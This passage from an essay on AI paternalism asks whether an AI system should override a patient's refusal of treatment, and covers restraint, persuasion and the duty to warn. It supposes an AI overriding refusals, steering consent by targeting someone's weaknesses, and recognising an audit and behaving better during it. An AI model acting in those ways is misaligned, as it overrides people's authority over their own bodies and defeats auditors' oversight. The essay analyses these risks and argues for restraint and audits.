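The off-switch figures also show the harm restraint can do. Suppose the system is 99.9% sure that treatment is right for each of 1,000 people, and it is right for about 999 of them. If people err 5% of the time, about 50 will refuse a treatment they should have accepted. Overriding all the refusals would help those 50 and wrong roughly one person for whom the treatment was a mistake. If the illness is fatal, restraint means letting about 50 people die who would have lived with treatment.

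The law already accepts deaths of this kind, including C's, after a court let her refuse dialysis. A better forecaster would let everyone count such deaths in advance without causing them, and the pressure to prevent them would be much greater. Defenders of restraint should admit this and argue that preserving 1,000 people's authority over their own bodies justifies accepting the deaths. Some people will not be persuaded, especially if the number of deaths rises.

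The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way under either policy. If patients knew that the system might treat them by force, some would never consult it. If more than about 5% of those 1,000 people stayed away and went untreated, overriding refusals would do more harm than respecting them. Nobody knows how many would stay away, but people do avoid doctors and police officers they don't trust.

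The system also doesn't have to hold back completely to avoid imposing an outcome test. It could ask Mara to wait a month, or to hear from one person who accepted the treatment and one who refused it. A short delay would do her little harm if her decline is slow, and it would protect people who refuse in a passing mood.

### Insincere restraint

A system could formally hold back from using what it knows and still get the result it wants, for example by raising the standard of reasoning or, as with ZX, by finding that the person lacks capacity for a related decision. Nagel discussed a similar suspicion about liberals, whose restraint seems to favour the results they want too often. He answered that some liberals defend people they detest. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, has supported the right of Nazis to demonstrate.

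Auditors could give an AI system the same kind of test. They might take 200 interviews in which independent examiners had found no fault in the person's reasoning, and show the system each one twice, once with a forecast of serious harm and once with a forecast of no harm. If the system judged the person incapable of deciding in 2% of the no-harm versions and 12% of the serious-harm versions, about 20 of the 200 people would have lost the right to decide because of the forecast alone. A capable system might recognise the audit and behave better during it, so the auditors would also need to examine its real decisions.

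### Persuasion

A system that sincerely refrains from force can still persuade. Existing AI systems are more persuasive than trained human debaters, and a superintelligent one might rarely need force. Suppose each conversation has a 10% chance of winning Mara over, whether or not the treatment is right for her. After 20 conversations, the chance that she has agreed is about 88%. With unlimited time, a system could get her signed consent almost as reliably as a system free to override her could impose the treatment.

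The forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* helps explain what would be wrong with this. It argues that a superintelligence does not take away people's agency just by knowing what they will do, any more than the laws of physics do. Agency depends on whether the decision still comes from the person. If a system has rewritten someone's brain, the resulting decisions are not legitimately that person's. The post suggests that too much help can have a similar effect, because the decision then depends more on the helper than on the person being helped.

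The post makes a much stranger positive proposal, which is to settle what a person legitimately wants by considering many hypothetical histories in which no superintelligence interfered with her. This faces the earlier difficulty of deciding which changes to a person count as improvements. It also could not replace asking Mara, who is available and has a view. One reply to the post raises a more ordinary worry, that people who get used to deferring to an AI system may never develop the skills they need to decide for themselves.

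A reasonable limit would let the system give its reasons openly and answer Mara's questions for as long as she wants to ask them. It should not choose arguments for their effect on her weaknesses, or keep returning to the subject after she has asked it to stop. This limit will sometimes be hard to apply, because a system that knows her well can't easily avoid knowing which arguments will persuade her. It could at least show its messages to an adviser she has chosen.

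### The duty to warn

None of this gives the system a reason to keep quiet. Even Mill's officer at the unsafe bridge would owe the man a warning if there were time. Under English law, doctors are likewise expected to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A patient may decline to hear the details, but Mara has asked for them.

The system should therefore tell her what it expects to happen and how sure it is. If it also thinks that refusing is a mistake, it should say so, since hiding a firm opinion would leave her worse informed about the advice she is getting. It should keep that opinion separate from its forecasts. She can check a forecast such as "You will probably need daily care by 75" against the system's record, but the record lends much less support to a judgement about her life, such as "You will have given up too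 much."

After that, the system should raise the subject again only if something has changed, because telling her the same thing every week would pressure her. For example, it might have revised its forecast, or the treatment might be about to stop working for someone at her stage.

The system should also warn Mara that if she refuses the treatment, she will probably decline until she can no longer weigh the decision, and somebody else will have to make it in her best interests. If the treatment could still help her then, they might choose it. The Mental Capacity Act lets an adult refuse a treatment in advance, for a time when she can no longer decide. The system should tell Mara this while she can still make that choice, even though it hopes she will change her mind.
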